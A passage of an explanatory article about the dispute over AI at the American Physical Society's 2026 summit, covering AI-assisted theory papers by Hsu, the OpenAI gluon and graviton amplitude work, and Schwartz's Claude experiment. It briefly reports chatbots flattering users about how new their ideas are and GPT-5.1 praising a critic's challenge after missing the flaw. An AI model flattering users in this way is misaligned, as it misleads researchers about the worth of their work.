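# The dispute over AI at the American Physical Society's 2026 summit

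## The summit, its attendees and the AI tools they were using

The Global Physics Summit is the annual meeting of the American Physical Society (APS), the US membership body for physicists. About 14,000 people attended the March 2026 summit in Denver, Colorado, where physicists disagreed about what the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) meant for the future of their profession. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard University who says that AI has made his research ten times faster, predicted that it would surpass human intelligence within five years. The next speaker, Matthew Ginsberg of the AI company Google DeepMind, answered that asking good questions is still the physicist's job. According to *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026), the audience had come for practical career advice but heard a much more philosophical discussion.

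*New Scientist* reported on the meeting on 24 March under the title "How AI shook the world's largest meeting of physicists". The society's own account, APS News' *How are physicists feeling about AI?* (2026), is calmer. It mentions "occasionally fiery debates" in the field, but several of the attendees interviewed for it called themselves "cautiously optimistic".

### The meeting

The APS is a non-profit organisation that publishes research journals as well as holding meetings, so its rules on AI affect physicists who never come to a summit. The summit is a recent merger of two older gatherings, the March Meeting and the April Meeting. Durrani (2026), in *The American Physical Society's 2026 Global Physics Summit opens in Denver*, recalls that physicists went to these to hear about new research, look for jobs and make a name for themselves. Occasionally they heard extraordinary news, as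 in 1987, when several groups presented the first data on high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. The APS president, Brad Marston, told Brown University (2026) that researchers too often stay inside their narrow disciplines, and that he hoped the merged meeting would draw students and early-career scientists out of theirs.

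The 2026 summit ran from Monday 16 to Friday 20 March in the Colorado Convention Center and online, with 23 satellite events in Africa, Asia and South America. The APS (2026) archive lists 12,233 presentations in 1,303 sessions. According to Physics World (2026), many talks lasted ten minutes, and at busy times attendees had to choose among more than 80 sessions at once. If 14,000 people were spread evenly across 80 sessions, each room would hold about 175, so most of those in Denver cannot have heard any particular argument about AI first-hand.

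Most sessions that week dealt with ordinary physics, such as superconductors, quantum computers, polymers and black holes, rather than AI. A fair number of titles mentioned AI, such as "AI-driven Generative and Inverse Materials Design and Discovery", but these were mostly about tools for a particular kind of problem. The blog post *APS March Meeting 2026, Day 3* (2026), one physicist's selection of that day's highlights, opens with a talk on the motion of electrons and nuclei. Attendees also had worries besides AI. The US government had restricted visas for almost 40 countries, and a session on "the crisis in American science" dealt with cuts to research. In Physics World's *Many-body effects at the world’s largest physics conference*, a first-time attendee says the first day was filled with quantum computing, funding, public engagement and the spread of "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated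 material) through the scientific process.

Many attendees were at the start of their careers. For the 2025 summit, which was about the same size, the APS expected more than 900 undergraduates and 5,500 graduate students. If the mix in Denver was similar, nearly half of the attendees were students. APS's *Spring 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes the 40 sessions on industry and careers that the organisers provided for them. A forecast about physics in five or ten years affects a student who has just begun a doctorate more directly than a professor with a permanent post, because the student will be looking for work at about that time.

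### How physicists train and divide their work

A US doctorate in physics usually takes five to seven years. In the first year, students mainly take courses and solve problems with known answers. In the second, they typically join a research group and take on a guided project, in which the supervisor picks a question that probably has an answer, suggests a method and checks the steps. After that, the work becomes open-ended. Students have to find their own problems and sometimes abandon them, and nobody can tell them in advance whether a solution exists. Physicists who judge AI use these stages as a scale, comparing a model to a first-year or second-year student.

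Along the way most students become either theorists or experimentalists. Theorists work by calculation and argument, for example by deriving what a proposed law of nature implies for a collision between two particles. Experimentalists build apparatus and take measurements. The boundary is loose, since both write computer programs and some people spend their whole careers on simulation. But it matters for what AI can take over, because theorists work mostly with symbols, code and text, while experimentalists also have to get physical equipment working, such as a vacuum chamber that must not leak.

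### Neural networks in physics before the argument

The AI systems in question are all neural networks. A neural network is a computer program that consists of many simple units, artificial neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

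The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. The weights *w* and the constants *b* are the network's parameters, and a program sets them during training. It feeds the network examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a network's size.

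Some of this technology came out of physics. Statistical mechanics explains how large numbers of simple parts, such as the atoms in a magnet, behave together. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used a mathematical model of unusual magnetic materials to design a network that could store patterns and reproduce them later, a simple form of memory. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, and others built on his work a few years later. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. As Physics Today explained at the time, a single artificial neuron performs only a very elementary computation, but striking abilities appear with enough neurons and training data. This idea is familiar to physicists because a superconductor also has properties that one would not guess from its individual electrons.

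By then particle physicists had relied for years on machine learning, the general name for programs that learn from data, including neural networks. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together. Its detectors don't show the resulting particles directly, so researchers have to infer from the readings which particles were there. They began using machine learning for this long ago, according to AIhub (2026), and the volume of data makes it hard to avoid. Katharine Leney, who works on the collider's ATLAS experiment, said in a press report reposted by Slashdot that there are about 40 million collisions a second, with a microsecond to decide which ones to keep. She also said that the experiment was already getting better results than physicists ten years earlier had expected from 20 times as much data, and gave AI much of the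 credit. A detector in a South Dakota mine will study neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, sent from Fermilab in Illinois. According to Physics Today, researchers could not process its data at all without AI.

These are specialised models, each a network trained for one scientific task. Physicists disagreed at first about whether the method could be trusted. One told *Science*, in a passage that CSUN (2017) reposted, that colleagues needed years of persuading before they accepted it as more than "hocus-pocus, black box stuff". Physicists can settle such doubts, for example by running a network on simulated collisions, where they set the right answers themselves, and counting its mistakes. They had no reason to worry that a program that sorts collisions would take their jobs, because it did work that no human could do at that speed, and building it gave them more to do. Hilary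 Egan, a data scientist at the National Laboratory of the Rockies who spoke at the summit, told APS News that only a couple of years ago researchers commonly worked very hard to develop a single model for one type of spectrum or data set.

Researchers throughout the meeting were still using specialised models. Simona Mei of the Université Paris Cité reported that AI had cut contamination from image artefacts (flaws that can pass for real objects) by 70 per cent in a search for galaxies. Orit Peleg of the University of Colorado Boulder, who studies how honeybees and fireflies communicate, said that AI can now identify and classify specific behaviours well enough to allow studies that nobody could do before.

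Theorists were among the last to take up machine learning, and they too began with specialised models. In slides from around 2023, for example, Schwartz describes two ways to train a network to simplify the long expressions that calculations of particle collisions often produce. These expressions are full of polylogarithms, a family of functions related to the logarithm, and there is no general recipe for finding the shortest equivalent form. In the first method, the known identities between polylogarithms are moves in a game, and the network learns to undo a series of scrambling steps. The second treats simplification as translation from a complicated language into a simple one. Both succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, and the translation method reached 91 per cent on expressions up to a certain level of complexity. The networks were useful for one awkward step, but the theorist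 still had to set up the calculation, carry out the rest of it and write the paper.

### What large language models changed

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and answers written prompts. Claude, GPT and Gemini are the best-known families. An LLM first learns to predict what comes next in a text, and further training then rewards useful answers and correct solutions. The translation method in Schwartz's slides used a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, so LLMs and specialised models differ more in size and training data than in architecture. Since algebra, computer code and scientific English can all be written as text, one LLM can handle all of them, and its users don't need to know anything about machine learning. The distinction between the two kinds of model may also become less clear. CERN is planning a model that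 could be as large and flexible as an LLM but would learn from physical data, according to *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (Duncombe, 2026).

With an LLM that only answers questions, the user has to run the code and check the output. An agent is an LLM that can do this work itself by running programs, reading and writing files, and carrying out many steps in sequence. Days after the summit, OpenAI's *How Researchers Are Using AI to Chase a New Physics* (2026) described an agent-based system that researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics had built from collider-simulation software and the company's models. The article says the system compressed weeks of theoretical work into minutes. Although OpenAI was describing its own product, the article gives an idea of the tools already available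 to theorists. One of the researchers, Amalia Madden, had started with much smaller requests, such as asking the AI to clear up a point of confusion.

These systems are harder to evaluate than the collision sorters were. Researchers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems. But an LLM was trained on much of the internet and may have memorized the answer to any problem discussed there. Kagan-Kans (2026) points out in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a fair test therefore needs problems that have never appeared online. In March 2026, many physicists were judging the systems by their own experience.

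The attendees' experience with AI was mostly with code. Four of those who spoke to APS News said they regularly used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) to help write programs. Abhijit Chakraborty, a postdoctoral researcher at Virginia Tech who works on quantum simulations, said that a four- or five-hour coding task could become a 10- to 15-minute conversation with a chatbot. His estimate covers only one kind of task, and the research around it does not speed up to match. Nearly everyone the magazine interviewed said the pace of AI's improvement surprised them most.

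They also had complaints. Theodore MacMillan, a doctoral student at Stanford, found that chatbots flatter users about how new their ideas are, which makes them a poor guide to what others have already done. Mei worried that chatbots lean towards consensus, because the fact that solves a problem may be one that few people have written down. The article draws on a handful of interviews, so it cannot show how common either the enthusiasm or the doubts were among 14,000 people.

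Still, this argument was sharper than the earlier one about black boxes because theorists earn their living by calculating, coding and writing, and LLMs had begun to do all three at once. By November, Kagan-Kans was asking what was left for theoretical physicists now that AI could do the calculations. The overlap is even closer for students, because a second-year guided project has a well-chosen question and a known method, so a supervisor could give it to an LLM instead. The physics blog 4gravitons objects, in *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren’t*, that such a project is mainly meant to train the student, and that the paper matters less. Experimentalists had less reason to feel replaced. Smidt (2026), who works on machine learning for physics at MIT, argues that machine learning enters fields of physics unevenly because they differ so much in scale, equipment and standards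 of evidence. Two physicists at the same session in Denver could therefore hold opposite views of AI and each be right about their own field.

The APS had seen enough of this to schedule an open discussion. The abstract of APS's *AI Town Hall* said the society would hear directly from members and named speakers from three bodies. Hal Finkel of the US Department of Energy was to present the Genesis mission, a government programme to build AI systems for science. Rachel Burley, the society's chief publications officer, spoke about its journals. Sarah Demers, a physicist at Yale University, chairs the APS Panel on Public Affairs, which was drafting a lasting APS position on the use of AI tools in physics. She listed what physicists do now, from generating hypotheses to quantifying uncertainties and sharing results, and said that using AI at any stage changes none of it. In September, Quanta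 Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) described her as seeing the potential for LLMs both to help and to harm physics.

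## 2025 to February 2026: the first AI-assisted theory papers and the doubts about them

Theorists had published research done with LLMs before the Denver meeting, although benchmark scores from 2025 gave little reason to expect it. TPBench, released in February 2025, has 57 theoretical physics problems, ranging from undergraduate exercises to research-level questions. The best models of the time failed most of the research-level ones. CritPt followed in September with 71 research challenges, which its makers also split into 190 smaller tasks. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had the top score but solved only about one in twenty of the full challenges. A model with a low average score can still contribute usefully to a particular project, because a researcher can ask it many times and keep a good answer. Before the end of the year, a physicist announced that GPT-5 had supplied the main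 idea of a published paper.

### Hsu's paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who has also founded several technology companies, had a paper accepted by Physics Letters B after peer review. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he wrote that he thought the Physics Letters B paper was the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped to publicise the Physics Letters B paper.

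The physics starts from the Schrödinger equation, which describes how the state of a quantum system, |Ψ⟩, changes with time:

iħ d|Ψ⟩/dt = *H*|Ψ⟩

Here *H*, the Hamiltonian, is a mathematical operation that represents the system's energy. In ordinary quantum mechanics *H* does not depend on the state, so the equation is linear. If two states each satisfy it, so does their sum, which is why a particle can remain in a superposition of two places. In the 1980s the physicist Steven Weinberg explored a nonlinear version, in which *H* depends on the state, for example through the average result a measurement would give. Hsu asked whether such a change is compatible with relativity.

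According to relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Physicists can therefore slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and their predictions must not depend on the slicing. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger found a form of the Schrödinger equation that moves the present forward at one point of space at a time. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, required that moving it forward at a point x and then at a distant point y should give the same state as doing so in the opposite order. For a nonlinear theory this leads to the condition

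[*H*(x) + *N*(x), *H*(y) + *N*(y)] + iħ(*D*(x|y) − *D*(y|x)) = 0

*N*(x) is the state-dependent addition to the Hamiltonian at x. The square brackets stand for the difference between applying two operations in one order and in the reverse order. *D*(x|y) is the change in *N*(x) from moving the present forward at y.

Hsu applied the condition to three models. In Weinberg's local model, the addition at each point depends only on an average at that point. This model met the condition as long as operations at distant points gave the same result in either order, a property called microcausality. Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution would destroy microcausality, so the model would eventually fail. A nonlocal model, which also uses averages from other places, failed outright. So did a 2021 proposal by the physicists Kaplan and Rajendran, who had tried to prevent faster-than-light influences by using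 only averages from each point's past.

The idea came from a test in which Hsu asked several models about a 2014 paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics that he had co-written, since a researcher can judge a model best on familiar work. GPT-5 summarised the paper well. As Hsu questioned it further, it proposed using Tomonaga and Schwinger's approach and produced the equations at the core of the new paper. Kajuri, a physicist in India, notes in *AI's First Physics Paper* that Hsu had given GPT-5 a substantial hint by telling it to look at the quantum state of the whole field. Tomonaga and Schwinger's approach is a natural choice after that hint, but Kajuri thought that deriving the condition was neat and not obvious.

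To check the work, Hsu had one copy of a model generate each step and separate copies look for mistakes. GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max did much of the calculation and helped to write the paper. According to the notes for *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold, the models also led him to pursue some ideas that went nowhere, and a referee prompted the test of Kaplan and Rajendran's model. Hsu compared the models to a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague". He described their role openly in his blog and in a companion article, but in the physics paper's acknowledgements he credited them primarily with checking results, formatting and exploring related work, and he did not say in that paper where its main idea came from.

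### The objection that the paper is wrong

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, at first made the milder complaint that the paper was probably correct but unnecessary, because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had settled the question 35 years earlier. He wrote this in the original version of *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), a post on his blog superposer. On 7 December, after looking more closely at the paper, he updated the post to say he thought the condition did not test what Hsu said it did.

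Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, uses examples to show that Hsu's condition separates local theories from nonlocal ones, whether or not they are linear. Some linear Hamiltonians that connect distant points directly fail the condition, while Weinberg's local model passes it despite being nonlinear.

The real obstacle involves entanglement, which is not part of the condition. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of a pair of entangled particles whose spins always point in opposite directions. Bob's Hamiltonian contains a nonlinear term λ⟨*Z*⟩*Z*, where *Z* measures whether his particle's spin points up (+1) or down (−1), and ⟨*Z*⟩ is its average. Before either of them measures, the average is zero, so the term vanishes. If Alice then finds her particle's spin pointing up, Bob's points down, the average becomes −1, and the term switches on immediately,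 however far away he is. Gisin and Polchinski had shown that nonlinear theories would let people send signals faster than light in this way.

Peter Woit of Columbia University took up the criticism in a blog post, *Theoretical Physics Slop*, in which he called the paper nonsense. He relied on Oppenheim for the physics. His own argument was about the profession, which he said had no way of recognising and suppressing worthless work even before AI made it easier to produce. A commenter who signed as Sabine found "nonsense" too harsh and said it was not what Oppenheim had meant. She expected a flood of AI-written papers but hoped it would finally force journals to stop publishing routine speculation, which Woit saw no reason to expect.

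Hsu replied to Oppenheim in the comments on superposer. He asked whether Oppenheim thought that Kaplan and Rajendran's model escaped the older argument, as its inventors believed, and pointed out that the model fails the new condition. He suggested that the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He agreed that the older results make nonlinear theories look very difficult, but physicists were still proposing them, and he thought the question worth re-examining with quantum field theory. This is a fair defence of the topic and of the result about one model, but it does not answer the objection that a local nonlinear theory passes the test.

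Kajuri took a middle position, agreeing that the condition detects nonlocality but arguing that it could still be useful where the nonlocality is hidden in the way a theory depends on the state, as in Kaplan and Rajendran's model. He also raised a problem that GPT-5 had missed. In the late 1990s Torre and Varadarajan had shown that, with more than one dimension of space, moving a quantum field between arbitrary slices of spacetime does not generally work, even for the simplest field. Hsu answered that their result concerned the accumulated change between distant slices, while his condition needed only tiny steps. Kajuri then asked Varadarajan, who said that the tiny steps were ill-defined too. Hsu suggested that the difficulty might disappear in a theory with a finite number of variables, and Kajuri found this plausible.

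Another critic, Diósi, disputed Hsu's argument that nonlinear evolution destroys microcausality. Unitary changes preserve the relations between operations, and Hsu had reasoned that nonlinear evolution is not unitary. In *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, Diósi (2026) answered that the operations do evolve unitarily, so microcausality survives and the local model meets the condition. In September, Diósi (2026) extended this into a general proof for theories that depend on the state through averages, in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*. In these theories, each initial state has its own unitary change.

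Oppenheim says that the local model violates relativity. Diósi says that its predictions do not depend on the slicing, but that it permits faster-than-light signals once someone measures an entangled system. They agree that Hsu's argument against it, the paper's central claim, fails. The result about Kaplan and Rajendran's model may still hold if the problem that Torre and Varadarajan found can be solved.

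Hsu, the models he used as checkers and the journal's referees all missed the error. Oppenheim also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none of them found the flaw until he pointed it out. GPT-5.1 then responded that his challenge was "exactly the right one". Most of the algebra was sound and the mistake was mainly in what the condition meant, so a line-by-line check had little to find. Oppenheim had used Claude to polish his rebuttal and to simulate a round of peer review, so he was not objecting to LLMs as such.

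### Gluon scattering with OpenAI

In February 2026 a group that included Andrew Strominger of Harvard published a result about scattering amplitudes that was much easier to check. Physicists use a scattering amplitude to work out how likely a collision between particular particles is to produce a given set of particles. They usually calculate it by adding up Feynman diagrams, each of which represents one way for the collision to happen. The simplest diagrams have no closed loops and give a first approximation, called the "tree-level" amplitude.

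Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, depending on whether its spin points along its direction of motion or against it. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, *n*, but the sum is sometimes very short. In 1986 Parke and Taylor found that when exactly two gluons, *r* and *s*, have minus helicity, the tree-level amplitude is simply

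i⟨*rs*⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩…⟨*n*1⟩)

where each ⟨*ij*⟩ is a number calculated from the momenta of gluons *i* and *j*. (The formula leaves out a factor that makes the total momentum balance.)

Textbooks generally treated the amplitude with only one minus gluon as zero when more than three gluons take part. In the usual argument, each gluon contributes a polarisation vector, which must be multiplied in the final expression by either another polarisation vector or a momentum. Physicists can choose these vectors so that all the products between two polarisation vectors are zero. Each of the *n* vectors must then be multiplied by a momentum, but a tree diagram supplies at most *n* − 2 momenta, so the amplitude is zero.

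Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found a gap in this argument. The convenient choice of vectors requires dividing by the numbers ⟨1*j*⟩, which is impossible if they are zero. All the ⟨*ij*⟩ are zero in what the authors call the half-collinear regime, so the amplitude need not vanish there.

This regime requires either momenta that are complex numbers or Klein space, a mathematical setting with two dimensions of time and two of space. It does not exist for real particles in ordinary spacetime, so the result does not predict a new kind of event at the Large Hadron Collider. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes the condition as a special alignment of the momenta but does not mention the extra dimension of time. Theorists study such settings because a simple formula there can reveal structure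 in the theory that the diagrams hide. The old rule still holds for generic momenta. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), a paper from August, derives it again and mentions the half-collinear results as the exception.

The humans and the models did different parts of the work. The physicists calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, by which point the expression had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro then simplified these expressions for the case in which one minus gluon decays into *n* − 1 plus gluons. It noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons:

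*A* = (½)ⁿ⁻² × (*s*₂ + *t*₂)(*s*₃ + *t*₃)…(*s*ₙ₋₁ + *t*ₙ₋₁)

Every *s* and *t* is either +1 or −1. The value of *s*ₘ is the sign of a number calculated from the momenta of gluons *m* and *m* + 1, and *t*ₘ is the sign of the same kind of number for gluon 1 and the combined momentum of gluons 2 to *m*. Each bracket is therefore −2, 0 or 2, and since there are *n* − 2 brackets, the amplitude, again without its standard outer factors, can only be −1, 0 or 1. For six gluons, the 32 terms reduce to a product of four brackets.

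An internal OpenAI model then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The proof uses a recursion relation, a rule for building large amplitudes out of smaller ones. For this kind of decay, almost all the building blocks are zero, and the one remaining term can be rewritten as the product above. The authors checked the formula by hand against the recursion relation. They also checked that it behaves correctly when the energy of one gluon goes to zero and obeys several other identities required of such amplitudes.

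Unlike Hsu's paper, the gluon result could be checked against criteria that physicists already agreed on. A wrong formula would probably have disagreed with the amplitudes for three to six gluons, and a specialist could have found the faulty step in a wrong proof. Hsu's models had no such criteria for judging whether their condition captured the right physical idea.

Two of the five authors, Alexandru Lupsasca and Kevin Weil, work for OpenAI, and the company chose the outside comments in its announcement. Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the paper "journal-level research". Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton said he had been curious about these processes for about fifteen years. He had always found it fiddly to look for simple formulas and had long suspected that computers could do it. He thought this example was especially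 well suited to AI, so his praise does not imply that the models would do as well elsewhere in physics.

Jakub Krys, who wrote his doctoral thesis on amplitudes of this kind, gives a more detailed assessment in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*. He had used the supposed zero in his daily work without questioning it, and he put his chance of finding the proof without strong help at below 5 per cent. He rejected the complaint that the AI had merely tidied up algebra, because such simplifications depend on knowing which steps to take and in what order. But he was almost certain that the humans had found the gap in the textbook argument on their own, which he considered the harder kind of contribution. OpenAI had not released the conversations behind the paper, so he could not tell how much the physicists had guided the models.

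Krys also tested whether a model could have found the gap. He switched off web search and gave Claude Opus 4.6 three versions of the question, running each three or four times. When he asked only whether the argument had any exceptions, Claude never considered special momenta. It found the gap only when he told it that the argument failed for a particular arrangement of momenta and asked for the arrangement and the kind of spacetime. That prompt gave away much of the discovery by revealing that there was a gap and roughly where to look. The experiment was small and covered only one problem, but it supports his view that the model was better at answering this question than at thinking of it.

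### The follow-up on gravitons

The same five authors published a second paper on 4 March, less than two weeks before the summit. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. The authors derived a general formula whose number of terms grows exponentially with the number of gravitons. For five gravitons it has 44 terms, but these reduce to a product of three brackets for a restricted kind of decay. They also showed that, under some assumptions, a known symmetry of gravity generates the amplitudes for this decay one graviton at a time, starting from three.

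These amplitudes may help with an older puzzle about self-dual gravity, a simplified version of Einstein's theory. Roger Penrose showed half a century ago that self-dual gravity has a rich set of solutions, and its tree-level amplitudes are supposed to contain the same information as those solutions. But physicists often assumed that the amplitudes were zero for more than three gravitons, which seemed to leave far too little information to describe what Penrose had found. The new amplitudes are nonzero for any number of gravitons.

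The authors state that GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal OpenAI model played a significant role at every stage. This time they released a conversation with GPT-5.2 Pro, dated 17 February, and Krys was surprised by how little the physicists had written. They pasted in the gluon paper, asked the model to generalise it to gravity and gave it two warnings about how the theories differ. Several later prompts were just "go ahead" or "yes please do that". Krys thought the work would have taken weeks or months without the AI, and that the humans had barely steered it.

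This understates what the physicists did. In one prompt, they told the model to simplify its result with a particular mathematical theorem, and in another they asked it to look for a special ordering of the momenta in which the formula would be shorter. They also specified which consistency checks should replace those in the gluon paper. The instructions were brief, but only a specialist could have given them. The model also had a complete worked example to follow, since the same group had just solved the gluon problem.

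### Finding ideas, and the mood in early 2026

In all these projects a person had chosen the general problem. Mario Krenn was developing AI tools for that earlier step, to generate research ideas. Schwartz mentions a paper from early November 2025 as one product of this work. He groups it with Hsu's paper as an example of using AI to find ideas, and treats the gluon paper as an example of using it for technical calculation. In his view, physicists still had to point the models in the right direction in every case, including his own project with Claude, because the models had "no clue what an interesting problem is yet". One published paper shows that such tools can produce a usable suggestion, but judging how good they are would also require knowing how many suggestions the researchers rejected.

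Physicists kept using LLMs despite the doubts about Hsu's paper. Oppenheim wrote in December that most of his colleagues now used them regularly, for discussing ideas, proofreading and even calculations. He described a major change over the previous six months. He was both excited and alarmed, since he expected AI to help the best researchers but also to bury many real breakthroughs under plausible but empty papers. Others doubted that better models would be enough to transform the field. On 6 February, 4gravitons (2026) joked in *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* that nobody would see an obviously successful theory of fundamental physics until AI had devoured the inner solar system.

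Schwartz's own paper came out on 5 January, and he received a great many emails and invitations to explain his method to physics groups around the world. At conferences, he wrote, people wanted to talk only about how to use Claude. He visited the Institute for Advanced Study that month, and says that soon afterwards it held an "emergency meeting" about using LLMs. His account was written for the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the people who invited him were presumably among the most interested in the subject. He does not say who called the meeting or what came of it. The institute is one of the world's best-known centres for theoretical physics, and both Arkani-Hamed and Guevara work there, so at least some of its physicists already knew at first hand what the models could do.

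## December 2025: the Claude experiment behind the tenfold claim

The paper that brought Schwartz those invitations, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), took him two weeks at the end of December 2025. He described the process in an essay, *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), which Anthropic published on 23 March, three days after the Denver summit closed. Vibe physics means doing research by instructing an LLM in words and leaving the calculations and code to it. Schwartz wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out a real calculation from beginning to end, guided only by text prompts. He concluded that it could, under close supervision, and that working this way had made his research ten times faster.

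### One number for the shape of a collision

When an electron collides with its antiparticle, a positron, the two can annihilate and produce a quark and an antiquark, which fly apart. Sometimes one of these also radiates a gluon. Detectors never record quarks and gluons themselves, because each turns into a narrow spray of ordinary particles called a jet. The C-parameter is a single number for the overall shape of this debris. To calculate it, physicists combine the momenta *p* of all the particles into a three-by-three table:

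Θⁱʲ = (Σ *p*ⁱ*p*ʲ/|*p*|) / (Σ |*p*|)

The sums run over the particles, and *i* and *j* stand for the three directions of space. The table has three characteristic numbers (its eigenvalues), λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. They add up to 1 and measure how the momentum is shared among three perpendicular directions. The C-parameter is

*C* = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

If all the particles move along one line, the λs are 1, 0 and 0, and *C* is 0. If they fly out evenly in all directions, each λ is 1/3 and *C* is 1.

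*C* can't reach 1 with only three particles. Their momenta have to balance, so the momenta lie in a plane and one of the λs is zero. That leaves *C* = 3λ₁λ₂ with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, which is at most 3/4. It equals 3/4 only when the three particles have equal energies and travel at 120 degrees to each other, which physicists call the Mercedes configuration, after the car maker's logo. *C* can exceed 3/4 only if the collision produces at least four particles and their momenta don't all lie in one plane.

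Experimentalists count how many collisions give each value of *C*, and theorists try to predict the resulting curve. The first approximation allows for only three particles, and its curve does not taper off towards 3/4. Two numbers, *s* and *t*, describe how far an arrangement departs from the Mercedes configuration, and close to it

*C* ≈ 3/4 − (81/16)(*s*² + *st* + *t*²)

The arrangements within a small amount ε of the maximum therefore fill an ellipse with an area proportional to ε. Equal slices of *C* contain about equally many collisions right up to the edge and none beyond it, so the curve drops from a finite height straight to zero. This edge is the Sudakov shoulder. Schwartz calls it a kink in the essay, but in the paper he shows it is a step. The kink occurs in the curve for thrust, a related measure of shape.

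The second approximation adds a fourth particle and fails just above the edge. The correction contains terms proportional to ln²*c* and ln *c*, where *c* = (8/3)(*C* − 3/4) is the distance past the edge, and ln²*c* grows without limit as *c* approaches zero. At *c* = 0.01, with the paper's value of 0.118 for the strength of the strong force, these terms add up to about 1.6 times the height of the step. The correction is then larger than the step it corrects, so the approximation has broken down, and a plot of it shows a spike that no experiment would find.

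Further approximations bring in higher powers of the logarithm. Nobody can calculate all of them completely, but the largest terms follow a pattern, and resummation is a way of adding up the whole pattern at once. The exponential function shows why this helps:

e⁻ˣ = 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + …

For x = 3, the first two terms add up to −2 and the first three to 2.5, but the complete sum is about 0.05. Similarly, the logarithms at the shoulder combine into a well-behaved factor, which removes the spike.

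### The central formula

Catani and Webber identified the shoulder in 1997 and resummed its largest logarithms. Schwartz later worked out a more systematic method with two colleagues, Bhattacharya and Zhang, and applied it to thrust and to another measure called heavy jet mass. The December project was to extend that method to the C-parameter and to include the second-largest family of logarithms as well, an accuracy that physicists call next-to-leading logarithmic, or NLL. The central result of the C-parameter paper is

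*R*(*c*) = *H* ∫ d*m*₁² d*m*₂² d*m*₃² d*k* *J*q(*m*₁²) *J*q̄(*m*₂²) *J*g(*m*₃²) *S*(*k*) θ(*cQ*² − *m*₁² − *m*₂² − *m*₃² − *Qk*)

*Q* is the total energy of the collision. The hard function *H* describes how the collision first produces the quark, the antiquark and the gluon. Each has a jet function *J*, which describes how it splits into a spray. The soft function *S* describes low-energy radiation between the jets. The step function θ is 1 when the expression in its brackets is positive and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts only combinations in which the jets and the soft radiation together push the collision past the edge by less than *c*. *R*(*c*) is roughly the chance that this happens. Physicists call this a factorization formula because it splits a complicated process into factors they can calculate separately.

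Above the shoulder, the predicted curve is the height of the step multiplied by 1 − *R*(*c*), plus smaller terms. Some radiation is almost unavoidable, so *R* falls to zero as *c* does, and the curve starts at the height it had just below the edge. As *c* increases, *R* rises towards 1 and the curve falls smoothly.

The calculation needed new jet and soft functions. Only momentum that leaves the plane can raise *C* above 3/4, so a jet that splits within the plane contributes nothing. A jet with mass *m* that splits at an angle φ to the plane adds 12 sin²φ *m*²/*Q*² to *c*. For heavy jet mass, the jet function depends only on the mass, and this difference was the project's main obstacle.

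### The rules and the plan

Schwartz chose the problem because it resembled a guided project for a second-year graduate student. It followed up on earlier work, the goal was clear, and he was confident that he could do the calculation himself. He reasoned that LLMs could already handle first-year coursework, and that if they failed on a project "where I know the answer and can check every step", they would certainly fail on the open-ended ones that come later. He first described the whole paper in a single prompt and gave it to all the leading models, which "all failed pitifully".

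He then set rules for guiding a model through it. He could give only text prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations. He could paste in output from GPT or Gemini if he had obtained it with text prompts too. According to *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026), Harvard's report on a panel discussion in April, Schwartz also checked the work with his own calculations but did not reveal them to the model. The rules still let him use everything he knew to decide what to ask next.

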